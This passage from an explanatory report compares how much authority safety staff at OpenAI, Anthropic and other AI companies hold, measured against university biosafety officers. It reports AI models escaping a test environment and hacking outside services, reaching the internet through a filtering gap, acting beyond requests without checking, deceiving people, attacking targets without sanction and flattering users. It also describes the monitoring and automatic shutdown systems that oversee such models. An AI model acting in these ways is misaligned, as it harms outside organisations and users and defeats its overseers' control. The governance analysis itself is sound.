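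Rules on changing the framework matter as much as rules on releases, because leaders who can rewrite the framework can remove a restriction instead of breaking it. Under the 2025 document, the advisory group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, and the leaders decide. Under the 2026 document, those who may propose changes include the advisory group, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the general counsel and senior executives. The legal department manages the process. Important changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board "for oversight", but the document doesn't require either body to consent. OpenAI must publish these changes, with its reasons, within 30 days.

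Ordinary employees can ask for a summary of a model's test results and the advisory group's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information, and can report suspected breaches of the framework. An engineer could therefore find out that the leaders had overruled the group. But finding out or complaining may not achieve much. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (The New York Times, 2026) reports that two employees emailed top executives about weak security months before OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment, and that the executives ignored them.

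### Powers to stop a training run

The Preparedness Framework mainly concerns the release of finished models, but in 2026 OpenAI's models caused trouble while the company was still training and testing them. OpenAI responded by giving some staff a power much closer to a biosafety officer's authority to stop work.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes an automated system that monitors models for signs of unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers.

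The 30-minute rule favours caution because the teams must pause if they are still unsure. If a colleague wants the run to continue, a safety researcher doesn't have to prove that the model is dangerous. But the research team is one of the three that respond, and its members may be quicker than the others to call an alarm false.

OpenAI went further in September with guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by earning rewards for doing tasks well. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that nobody should continue such a run on a leading model without structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, which is an evidence-based argument about risk like those that aviation and nuclear power companies use.

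*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes several checks that OpenAI's training safety guidelines place on the people who want a training run. Another employee writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in the argument and gives an independent view of the risk, and the training team must answer it. Senior leaders, including the head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. The Safety and Security Committee can see the documents. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

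On paper, this gives OpenAI's head of safety a veto that the advisory group never had. The other two named reviewers lead research and probably want most runs to go ahead, but the head of safety doesn't need to persuade them. That avoids one weakness of IBCs, whose sceptical members can be outvoted by colleagues who defer to a star researcher. Deference is more likely to weaken the dissent report, because its author may have to criticise people who will later assess or promote them.

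It is less clear what would happen if the chief executive wanted to continue a run that the head of safety had vetoed. The Preparedness Framework reserves all final decisions for the chief executive or a designee, although those rules predate the guidelines. If the chief executive can override the head of safety, or replace them with someone more agreeable, the veto is only a power to delay. OpenAI described the guidelines as initial and said it was still working on a framework to codify them.

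The automatic pause may be more dependable because it doesn't require anyone to confront a senior colleague, as a student must to stop a PI's experiment. The run would stop unless someone took responsibility for the alert. The guidelines also hold a run's leaders accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews, much as Texas Tech's president wanted safety to count in professors' evaluations after the explosion there.

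OpenAI has since built a central system that can carry out such orders within 35 seconds by stopping a research job's model output, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November. That doesn't settle who may give the order or who may restart the job.

### Outside advisers and assessors

OpenAI has also brought in outsiders, who mostly have the power to examine and advise. In December 2025 it announced a Frontier Risk Council of experienced security practitioners, which Coulton (2025) described in *OpenAI* as an advisory group.

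In November 2026, OpenAI announced a pilot programme that lets outside organisations work on its premises. Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce are to assess how well OpenAI's models behave and how well its safeguards and monitoring work. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes procedures for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing findings.

Outside assessors don't need promotions from OpenAI's research leaders, and if they can publish, they can tell people whom the company's own staff can't. But they still depend on OpenAI for access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sam Altman had said outside researchers would get "employee level" access, but that the pilot appears much more restrictive.

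### Anthropic's officer, board and Trust

Anthropic gave one official more power than OpenAI gave its advisory group. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive together made the final decision on whether a model was safe enough to deploy. If both had to agree, each had a veto. The officer also received anonymous reports from staff about possible breaches, and had to tell the board promptly about any breach that posed a material risk.

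In October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Losing Kaplan would seriously harm the company, so he could refuse a colleague's request with less fear for his career than a mid-level official could. But a chief science officer also shares responsibility for the research he might have to stop, as the director of a biosafety level 4 laboratory often does.

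Anthropic has since reorganised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) around Risk Reports that it publishes periodically. The current version of the policy took effect on 8 July. Each report describes the dangers of the company's models and explains why it is continuing to develop and deploy them. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic can declare in a report that the risk from the whole industry is unacceptably high and still go ahead. An alarming finding therefore doesn't necessarily stop development or deployment, but publishing the reports makes it harder to hide.

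The reports also cover models that Anthropic has not released. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes a review that takes place before staff start using a new model internally. It also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's model, of part of the report's risk assessment. Claude has no career to protect, but its approval can't count as independent because Anthropic trained it.

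Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust have a say in one important case. The Trust is a separate body that Anthropic created to choose some of its directors, and its members have no financial stake in the company. If a competitor already sells a model that gives would-be attackers dangerous help, Anthropic might argue that its own model would add little risk. If it relies partly on such an argument to go ahead, the chief executive needs both the board and the Trust to approve the Risk Report.

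A veto makes sense here, because every company could justify releasing a dangerous model by pointing to the others. OpenAI instead sets conditions. It may relax its safeguards if a competitor has released a comparably dangerous model without similar protection, but only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. These conditions limit the company's actions more strictly, but its leaders judge whether it has met them.

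The Trust gained further powers in April 2026. According to Anthropic, the Trust can now ask for an outside review of a Risk Report and receives regular briefings. Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers, so it can't choose a lenient one on its own. The policy also requires an outside review if a model is "highly capable" and the published report is "significantly redacted". GovAI calls the first condition a very high bar. Anthropic itself decides whether the redactions are significant, so the Trust's right to ask for a review may prove more useful than this requirement.

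The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, read the new policy as giving vetoes to the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and the Trust when a model's abilities advance greatly. He also thought the policy's flexibility left outsiders relying mainly on trust in the company. Anthropic issued two more versions within ten weeks of the April changes, which gives that criticism some force. But the April changes did make the company's leaders somewhat easier to check.

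A chief executive can still be more cautious than the rules require. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced a pause in general releases of new advanced models in November 2026.

### How the two companies compare

The table applies the four tests of a biosafety officer's independence to the main internal safety adviser at each company. The details for OpenAI come from its 2025 framework, and those for Anthropic's officer come from its May 2025 policy, with that policy's 2026 changes noted.

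| | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | The chief executive or a designee, for one-year terms | Not stated in the policy |
| Who controls the budget | The chief executive or a designee; the amount is not in the framework | The officer oversaw whether the work had enough resources; the amount is not in the policy |
| Who can overrule | The chief executive or a designee, whose decision the board can reverse | The officer decided jointly with the chief executive; since 2026, some Risk Reports also need approval from the board and the Trust |
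| Direct access to the board | No stated right; the board's committee can require reports from the company's leaders | The officer had to tell the board about serious breaches; since 2026, the Trust has received regular briefings |
| Strongest power | To advise | To veto, if both decision-makers had to agree |

Anthropic's officer does better on most of these tests, but the comparison favours a company whose officer is also a senior executive. OpenAI's advisers may be more willing to criticise a model because they don't have to answer for the decision to release it.

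### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, required staff to draw up a response plan when tests gave early warning that a model was approaching a dangerous level of ability. The plan then needed review and approval from one or more bodies, such as the laboratory's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council or a Google-wide compliance council.

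A council that must approve a plan can do more than advise. But the framework named the councils only as examples, so an outsider couldn't tell which ones had to approve a given plan. Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder and its chief AGI scientist, led the AGI Safety Council. Like Kaplan at Anthropic, he had both the standing to refuse colleagues and a large stake in the research. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, Google's listed parent company, whose board sits above these councils and has many other businesses to oversee.

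The frameworks Microsoft and Meta published the same month let the staff who did the testing advise, but left the decision to executives. At Microsoft, staff sent their assessment and a recommendation to the executive officers in charge of AI governance, who could approve the release or delegate the decision. At Meta, a leadership team could approve a model, ask for more testing or require further safeguards.

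Elon Musk's xAI was vaguer, saying in its 2025 framework that it intended to designate "risk owners" responsible for dealing with particular dangers. Naming one person makes it harder for everyone to assume that a colleague is handling the problem, but a risk owner who can't delay a release may only end up taking the blame for it.

All four companies may have changed these arrangements since 2025.

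### Moving and dissolving safety teams

A framework may assign a task to a team that the company later breaks up. In early 2025, OpenAI (2025) listed a preparedness team that forecast and measured catastrophic risks, research teams for safety and alignment, and platform safety teams that monitored how people used its products. The company has since reorganised several times.

In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team, which had existed for about 16 months, and moved the members to other jobs. It called this a routine reorganisation at a fast-moving company. The team mainly explained the company's mission to staff and the public, so disbanding it probably had little effect on model testing.

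The end of the Preparedness team later became public. It matters more because the advisory group relied on the team's testing. The Frontier Governance Framework had listed the head of preparedness as one of the people who could propose changes to the rules. The move may have brought testers closer to the researchers, but a tester who joins a research group may also get a boss who wants the model finished. Whether the move weakened the testers depends largely on who now assesses them and whether they can still take a bad result to the advisory group without that boss's approval.

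Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, published on an obscure website, reports that Altman delegated oversight of safety to concentrate on infrastructure. If that is right, safety staff would have a boss with more time for them but lose direct access to the person who makes the final decisions.

Dismissals can also affect safety work. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety and alignment employees, who then wrote to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. Jasmine Wang had co-led the company's work on safety cases, Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the summer's break-in, and Mikita Balesni had worked on detecting misaligned behaviour. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three denied leaking to the press and said they had followed the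 norms the company then had for working with outsiders.

The letter gives only one side of the dispute, and a company may have good reasons to dismiss people who do important safety work. Balesni wrote that he had been coordinating with board members and senior executives and had kept his managers informed. If so, access to the company's leaders did not protect his job. The three asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, because they worried that their former colleagues would otherwise be afraid to raise concerns.

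## Holding back an AI model: what the record shows

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training or releases for safety reasons in the second half of 2026. These decisions demonstrate the authority of safety staff only if the staff could have imposed them on leaders who wanted to go ahead. A chief executive who prefers to wait will hold back a model whether or not the safety team has a veto.

That test is hard to apply, because outsiders rarely learn what would have happened if the leaders had disagreed. It helps to know who raised the concern, who opposed it, who made the decision, what the company lost by delaying and whether anyone reversed the decision. A lack of open conflict doesn't prove that a safety team is weak. Like a biosafety committee that never refuses a proposal, the team may settle problems before anyone sets a launch date. It may also persuade leaders it couldn't overrule,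 which can make a model safer but works only while those leaders are willing to listen.

### Google's two chatbots

Two star researchers at Google, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, built a chatbot that became known as LaMDA and pressed the company to let the public try it. Shazeer had helped invent the transformer, the design behind most current language models. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that executives turned them down several times, at least once because the chatbot didn't meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Both men left in 2021 and founded a rival, Character.AI. In 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed the start-up's technology and brought them back.

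The executives also had a reputation and a very profitable search engine to protect, and they gave up their caution once they faced competition. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google prepared its own chatbot, Bard, using a version of LaMDA. Two employees who reviewed AI products tried to stop the launch because they thought Bard made inaccurate and dangerous statements, according to The New York Times. Their director, Jen Gennai, edited their assessment, and Google released Bard in March 2023. Gennai said she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added risks to the document. Google called the release a limited experiment.

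Google did what its executives wanted both times. Its safety standards prevailed over two star researchers while the executives were cautious, but its safety reviewers couldn't stop a launch that the executives had decided they needed.

### Two early commitments at OpenAI

OpenAI and Microsoft set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India before the board had approved it. The New York Times reported the episode in June 2024, relying on Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who had refused to sign the company's exit contract. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used an OpenAI model, then acknowledged that they had and said the board approved the tests later. Kokotajlo said the board did nothing to stop the wider release after it found out about the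 tests.

OpenAI's directors also struggled to learn what the joint board had approved. According to Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025), Altman told them that it had cleared three contentious additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for the records and found approval for only one. The directors heard about the Indian tests from an employee. Microsoft went ahead with the tests without asking the reviewers, so it never had to overrule them. There is no sign that Microsoft faced any consequences for the tests, or that anyone reversed them.

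The Superalignment team's dispute was about resources. In July 2023, OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, but the promise was ambiguous. It could mean 20% throughout the next four years, or 20% in total over those years, an average of 5% a year. It also didn't cover chips that OpenAI bought later, so the team's share of the company's computing power would shrink as the company grew.

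On either reading of OpenAI's public promise, the safety team got less computing power than it expected. People who spoke to Fortune in 2024 said that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips. Jan Leike, who raised the problem, said he had disagreed with the leaders about the company's priorities for some time before reaching a breaking point. OpenAI lost a prominent researcher when he resigned, but his resignation didn't get the team its computing power. The episode shows that the team couldn't enforce even a public promise, though the dispute wasn't about whether to release a particular model.

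### Releases that went ahead

Safety staff sometimes object to how little time they get to test a model, rather than to the model itself. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI squeezed the Preparedness team's tests of GPT-4o into about a week before the model's launch in May 2024. Employees said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe, and one said "we basically failed at the process". OpenAI said it had not cut corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The team finished the tests, so leaders didn't override a finding of danger, but the launch date determined how much testing the team could do.

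An update to the same model in April 2025 is a clearer case, which OpenAI described in its own review. Some expert testers said the updated model's behaviour felt slightly off, but automated tests and a trial with users looked good, and OpenAI released it. The model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days and later said that releasing it was the wrong call. The decision wasn't reckless, because the testers had only a vague impression to set against favourable numbers. But the burden of proof fell on the testers rather than on the people who wanted the release.

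Documents that New Mexico filed in a lawsuit against Meta suggest that Mark Zuckerberg approved letting minors use AI companions, although safety staff had warned that the chatbots could hold sexual conversations. Meta said the state had quoted selectively and that Zuckerberg had wanted to keep explicit companions away from younger users. When Reuters reported on the documents in January 2026, a trial was approaching and Meta had already suspended teenagers' access while it prepared a new version.

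Elon Musk had long complained that xAI's chatbot Grok was too restricted, a source told CNN that January. At the time, users were producing sexualised images of real people with Grok, and three members of xAI's small safety team had recently left. The company restricted the feature after regulators in several countries began investigating. CNN's account doesn't establish that the three had tried to stop the feature or left because of it, so the case is better evidence that Musk wanted fewer restrictions than that the safety team was overruled.

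The staff in these cases had different worries, and consumer chatbots pose different dangers from models that can hack. But Meta and xAI both retreated while under outside pressure.

### Four decisions in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Over the next four months, OpenAI and Anthropic made four major decisions to hold back AI models.

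| Decision | Source of the concern | Known opponents | Who decided | Main cost | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI slows training, August | The July break-in and tests of a new model, Astra | None reported | OpenAI, without naming anyone | Delays to research | A two-week pause ended, but the largest planned run stayed on hold |
| OpenAI halts work on its most capable models, September | An alert from its monitoring system | None reported | OpenAI, without naming anyone | Interrupted research, and one model's training | OpenAI said on 23 October that work had resumed |
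| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Poor results in alignment tests | None reported | OpenAI, without naming anyone | A flagship release | OpenAI kept the base model for later versions |
| Anthropic delays its next model, November | Chief executive Dario Amodei | None reported | Amodei announced it | At least six weeks | Due to end in January, unless Anthropic extends it |

Someone inside these companies may well have argued against each decision, but no opponent is known, so none of the four can pass the test for authority.

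### OpenAI's slowdown in August

After the break-in, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI explained on 18 August that it had soon restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then decided case by case which workloads could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued.

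Astra, which had played no part in the break-in, raised a separate concern. On 7 August OpenAI said early tests could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. In July, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) had pointed out that OpenAI's framework required it to halt development of such a model. OpenAI announced a milder response. It would slow Astra's development and pause any internal activity that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

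By 18 August some of Astra's training was running under the new controls, while many other workloads were still waiting. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra*, and released the model later that month.

OpenAI may have complied with the wording of its rule. In early August it had not yet concluded that Astra was at the Critical level, and the rule required a halt only until the company had specified the safeguards. But OpenAI wrote the rule and judged both when it applied and when the company had done enough to continue. A PI also makes the first judgement about which rules apply to an experiment, but a biosafety committee can reject it.

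Two research leaders spoke publicly about the new controls. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, talked about the urgency of preparing for such models, and Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, said the company now had requirements that varied with the risk, as eWeek reported. Support from research leaders makes a slowdown much easier to carry out, and it suggests that safety staff didn't have to impose this one on the research side of the company.

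The slowdown also delayed safety research, which involves running the models. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into the new secure environments first. A safety team that asks for a halt may therefore have to interrupt its own experiments, whereas a biosafety officer who closes a laboratory usually loses nothing.

### The halt in September

On 20 September an OpenAI research model was answering a question using a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the network's filtering, through which it contacted a chatbot on the public internet. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

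OpenAI abandoned that model's training and planned a new run with further alignment work. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. In its safety case, OpenAI had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch it if it did, according to a company report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it, but the detection didn't stop the run.

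The published accounts don't mention anyone who wanted the run to continue, so the delay looks like a failure of equipment and procedure, not of authority. If OpenAI's 30-minute rule for urgent alerts applied to this alert, its teams missed the deadline by about two hours.

OpenAI set the conditions for restarting and judged for itself whether it had met them. It had to confirm that it had closed the gap, then have people attack the system to look for other gaps. On 23 October the company said it had resumed frontier AI training and had barred internet access during training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

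The central halt system that OpenAI described in November deals with the equipment problem. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it connects every research job in which a model produces output, keeps working when other systems fail, and stops the models if it breaks down. If it had worked as designed in September, it could have ended the run within a minute of someone deciding to intervene. But the system helps safety researchers only if they have the right to order a halt.

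### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

While that halt was in force, OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked without checking with them, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

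Of the four decisions, OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 is the best evidence that a safety team's findings changed what a company did. The stated reason was a set of test results, not a break-in by the model. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the decision also disappointed customers the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic.

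It is still unclear whether Altman or the product executives wanted to launch, or whether Jain could have stopped them. OpenAI's framework leaves the final decision to the chief executive or a designee. Jain may have made the decision as that designee, recommended it to someone else, or simply been the best person to explain it.

The company also had commercial reasons to hold the model back. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within the scope of its task and making it too lazy to push through difficulties, as quoted in Kobie (2026), *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. That is partly a question of product quality, because customers don't want a model that misleads them about what it has done. The cancellation may have been easy to accept, just as laboratory scientists readily follow safety rules that also protect their experiments. A dangerous model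 that worked exactly as customers wanted would better test the safety team's authority.

OpenAI's standard was not obviously strict, either. On the day of the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute published tests of GPT-6 Astra, which was already on the market. In simulations, the model made unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models and created fake identities to deceive software developers. It often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, so it might behave better outside one. The institute's testers still found the results concerning, partly because the model attacked targets it had described as real.

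### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. Pre-training is the first and longest stage of training. He said the company would use the time to strengthen security and alignment, and would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. He also said no particular incident had prompted the decision, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

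A six-week delay matters in this industry. Amodei wrote that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a competitor could use the time to catch up or pull ahead. Investors didn't seem alarmed. Anthropic's share price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, 11 days after the company sold shares to the public. Other news may have moved the price, but the rise doesn't support the idea that shareholders always punish caution.

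Amodei also announced an experimental waiting period. After training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). A fixed period gives safety staff time to examine a model without having to ask for it in each case. It could strengthen their position with eager researchers, who would need an exception from the company to start sooner. It restrains the chief executive only if someone else can refuse him that exception.

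Amodei's delay is a clear example of a leader choosing caution. A safety team may have urged him to delay, but he presented it as the company's own decision to hold itself to a higher standard.

### Staff authority or leaders' caution

The events of 2026 can be read as showing that safety staff had begun to have real influence. In July, more than a thousand people at leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for "pacing", a slowdown that would let safety work catch up. Jasmine Wang, then on OpenAI's safety staff, had coined the term, according to a letter described in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Two months after the open letter, Altman and Amodei were both using the word. Within weeks, OpenAI had cancelled a major release over alignment tests.

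The letter may have been more effective because safety staff weren't the only people who signed it. OpenAI's board lost in November 2023 partly because nearly all the employees opposed it. A safety team backed by many ordinary researchers doesn't face that problem, and executives who depend on those researchers have a reason to listen. But this is leverage rather than authority, and it lasts only as long as the researchers agree with the safety team.

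The other reading is that leaders slowed down because of the incidents and the pressure that followed. On 12 September, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Musk's AI company all endorsed slower development within nine hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) described the announcements 51 days before the midterm elections, when data centres were unpopular and members of Congress were demanding action. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their appeals were either an attempt to shape regulation in their own favour or an election-season ploy.

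The companies then slowed down, at some loss to themselves, which partly answers Sacks's suspicion. But the slowdown doesn't show who inside the companies had the power to insist on it.

The months before the break-in fit the second reading better. OpenAI already had safety staff, a framework and an advisory group, but executives ignored two employees who warned them about weak security. In its technical report on the break-in, OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The major pauses came only after the models had hacked other companies. If staff warnings were enough to hold back a model, at least one of these warnings should have produced a delay before July. However, the incidents may also have made executives take later warnings more seriously.

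The dismissals of Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni in October are weak evidence for the same conclusion. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator investigating the break-in. Wang said the stated reason for her dismissal was that she had opened an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for work and had since asked the IT staff to remove it. OpenAI said all three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

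If OpenAI is right, the case has little to do with authority over models. Even so, the remaining staff may not know what work with outsiders is allowed, and people who fear for their jobs are less likely to insist on a delay.

Both readings can be partly true. After an incident, leaders may be afraid to reject advice they used to ignore. Staff would then have influence for as long as leaders remembered the incident, without any new formal power. Another pause that everyone supported would be much weaker evidence than a documented case in which the head of safety refused a run that the chief executive wanted, and the run didn't happen. OpenAI requires staff to record its advisory group's recommendations and the decisions that follow, so the company may already have evidence that outsiders lack.

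### Compared with a laboratory stop order

The September halt is the decision most like a laboratory stop order. Something dangerous happened during the work, staff stopped the work, and the company fixed the fault before restarting. The main difference is in the restart, because managers at Berkeley Lab need the safety division's agreement to resume halted work. OpenAI published the technical conditions for its restart, but didn't say in its announcement of the pause whether the head of safety or anyone outside the research organisation had to agree that it had met them.

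Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was more like a biosafety committee refusing a proposal, except that OpenAI had already built and tested the model. Anthropic's delay was closer to a principal investigator postponing her own experiment. The delay may have been wise, but a university wouldn't count such a postponement as evidence that its biosafety officer had any power.

The wider pauses in August and September partly resembled the shutdown at Fort Detrick, where officials stopped every experiment after a problem involving one contractor. A broad halt is safer when nobody knows how far a fault extends, and OpenAI had good reason to think a gap in one run's network might affect others. But a broad halt also stops harmless work, and the people whose work is stopped may resist the next one. OpenAI reduced the disruption in August by reviewing each workload separately and letting some resume early.

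Universities seem to close laboratories for safety reasons very rarely, whereas OpenAI announced two pauses in less than two months. This comparison makes OpenAI look more cautious than it should, because OpenAI's experiments had broken into other organisations, which few professors' experiments do. University of Wisconsin administrators also closed Gary Splitter's laboratory only after federal inspectors had found his unapproved bacteria. Neither case is evidence of what the institution's own safety staff could have done without an outside event.

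### Whether a company should decide alone

Jackson thought OpenAI was right to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra but worried that the decision was OpenAI's to make. He pointed to the company's repeated failures to contain its models and its delay in telling Australian officials that its agents had got into a government health data site. But his main objection applies to any company. Each has a strong financial reason to offer the best model, and a company that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't. Even if OpenAI kept making good decisions, Google, Meta or Musk's company might not. He therefore wanted governments to be able to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

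This argument applies whether safety staff or executives control the decision. A safety team with a complete veto at one company still couldn't delay a dangerous model at another, and its colleagues would probably blame it for lost customers. If every company had to meet the same requirement, a safety team could ask for a delay without asking its employer to fall behind domestic competitors.

The strongest objection to such a rule is that it would not bind every company. Sacks and others argued that slowing down in the United States would let Chinese developers catch up. Amodei accepted part of this in September, when he wrote that democracies could safely slow down by no more than their companies' lead. That limits how long a mandatory delay should last, but a rule could still require tests that can be finished within that lead. A second, practical objection is that a government agency may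 know less about a new model than its developers and may take too long to assess it.

The companies no longer publicly defend deciding alone. OpenAI says it wants to work with Congress on mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. In his November essay, Amodei called for compulsory testing by government agencies or outside organisations they license. He also wanted to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. Established companies might benefit from rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow, so their support doesn't prove that a particular rule is good.

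If an outside body could refuse a release, the company's leaders couldn't overrule it. Safety staff have not been shown to have that power. The outside body would still depend on people inside the company for much of its information. OpenAI's own monitoring system raised the alarm on 20 September, and an inspector who visited only before a release would have arrived too late to stop that run.

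## Compliance professionals and research peers as safety staff

Someone inside the institution has to examine an experiment or an AI model first, no matter who has the final say over it. That person may be a scientist who does similar work or a safety and compliance professional. Universities use both, while AI companies seem to have relied mainly on scientists.

### Two types and three mixed cases

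Compliance professionals are trained in rules, risk assessment and inspection. They earn promotion by running a sound safety programme, and they need the respect of administrators, regulators and other safety staff. Research peers, who have the same scientific training as the people they review, earn promotion through discoveries or better models and need the respect of other researchers.

Running a review committee's procedures is probably the purest compliance job in biosafety. People who do it can earn a separate credential for their knowledge of committee regulations, according to the regional association page *Education, Training, and other Opportunities*. A chief scientist who also rules on safety, as Jared Kaplan did at Anthropic, is at the other extreme, and many people fall somewhere between.

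| | Training | What advances their career | Whose respect they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosafety officer with a doctorate | Research, then safety work on the job | A larger programme and more staff | Administrators, inspectors and other officers |
| Professor who chairs an IBC | Research | Papers and grants, with some credit for committee service | Other professors |
| AI researcher who tests for dangerous capabilities | Usually machine learning | A reputation for good research | Other AI researchers |

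A reviewer's training affects what they can notice, while their career and reputation affect what they risk by refusing. An officer with a doctorate may follow a virologist's argument as well as a colleague would, but is still a compliance professional and doesn't lose a collaborator by rejecting it. A professor who temporarily holds a compliance post remains a research peer, and will go back to needing colleagues' votes and equipment.

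AI testers do the work of inspectors but have the title of researcher. OpenAI advertised one such job as *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety*, on a team that measures dangerous abilities and keeps safeguards on track. Someone who takes the job will probably expect a research career, so the tester counts as a research peer. If the tests became routine and companies promoted people for running them reliably, the job would become more like a compliance job.

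### The biosafety profession in figures

In the surveys that Tran analysed, the share of biosafety professionals with a doctorate rose from 27% in 2013 to 50% in 2024.

The profession is also ageing. David Gillum, the former Arizona State safety chief, estimated in Issues in Science and Technology in 2023 that 54% of officers were over 50, and cited a survey in which six times as many were over 70 as under 30. In Tran's figures for 2024, about 49% were aged 50 or over, 43% had more than 15 years' experience, and the share under 40 had fallen from 27% in 2013 to 17%.

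Officers' average pay rose from $88,008 in 2013 to $127,351 in 2024. After inflation, the rise was about 8% and not statistically significant, even though officers had become much better qualified. Officers who supervised more people earned more, after Tran adjusted for experience, education and other factors. Those who spent more of their time on biosafety or record-keeping earned less. An ambitious officer may therefore have to become a manager and depend more on the administrators who worry about losing grants.

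ABSA International offers two voluntary credentials. An examining board approves applicants for registration, and certification also requires a written exam. To sit the exam, applicants with a doctorate need three years' experience managing a biosafety programme, and those with only a bachelor's degree need six, according to ABSA International's *Certified Biological Safety Professional (CBSP)*. They must have spent at least 51% of their working time managing the programme, so officers for whom biosafety is only a small part of the job couldn't count their current work.

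ABSA International (2025) also changed its registration requirements from July 2025. Applicants now need a course in microbiology or molecular biology, and those without a degree in biology or a related science need the equivalent of ten years' experience. The *Credentialing Maintenance (CM) Program Guide* (2022) requires holders of either credential to keep up their professional development in five-year cycles.

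### Biosafety as a science

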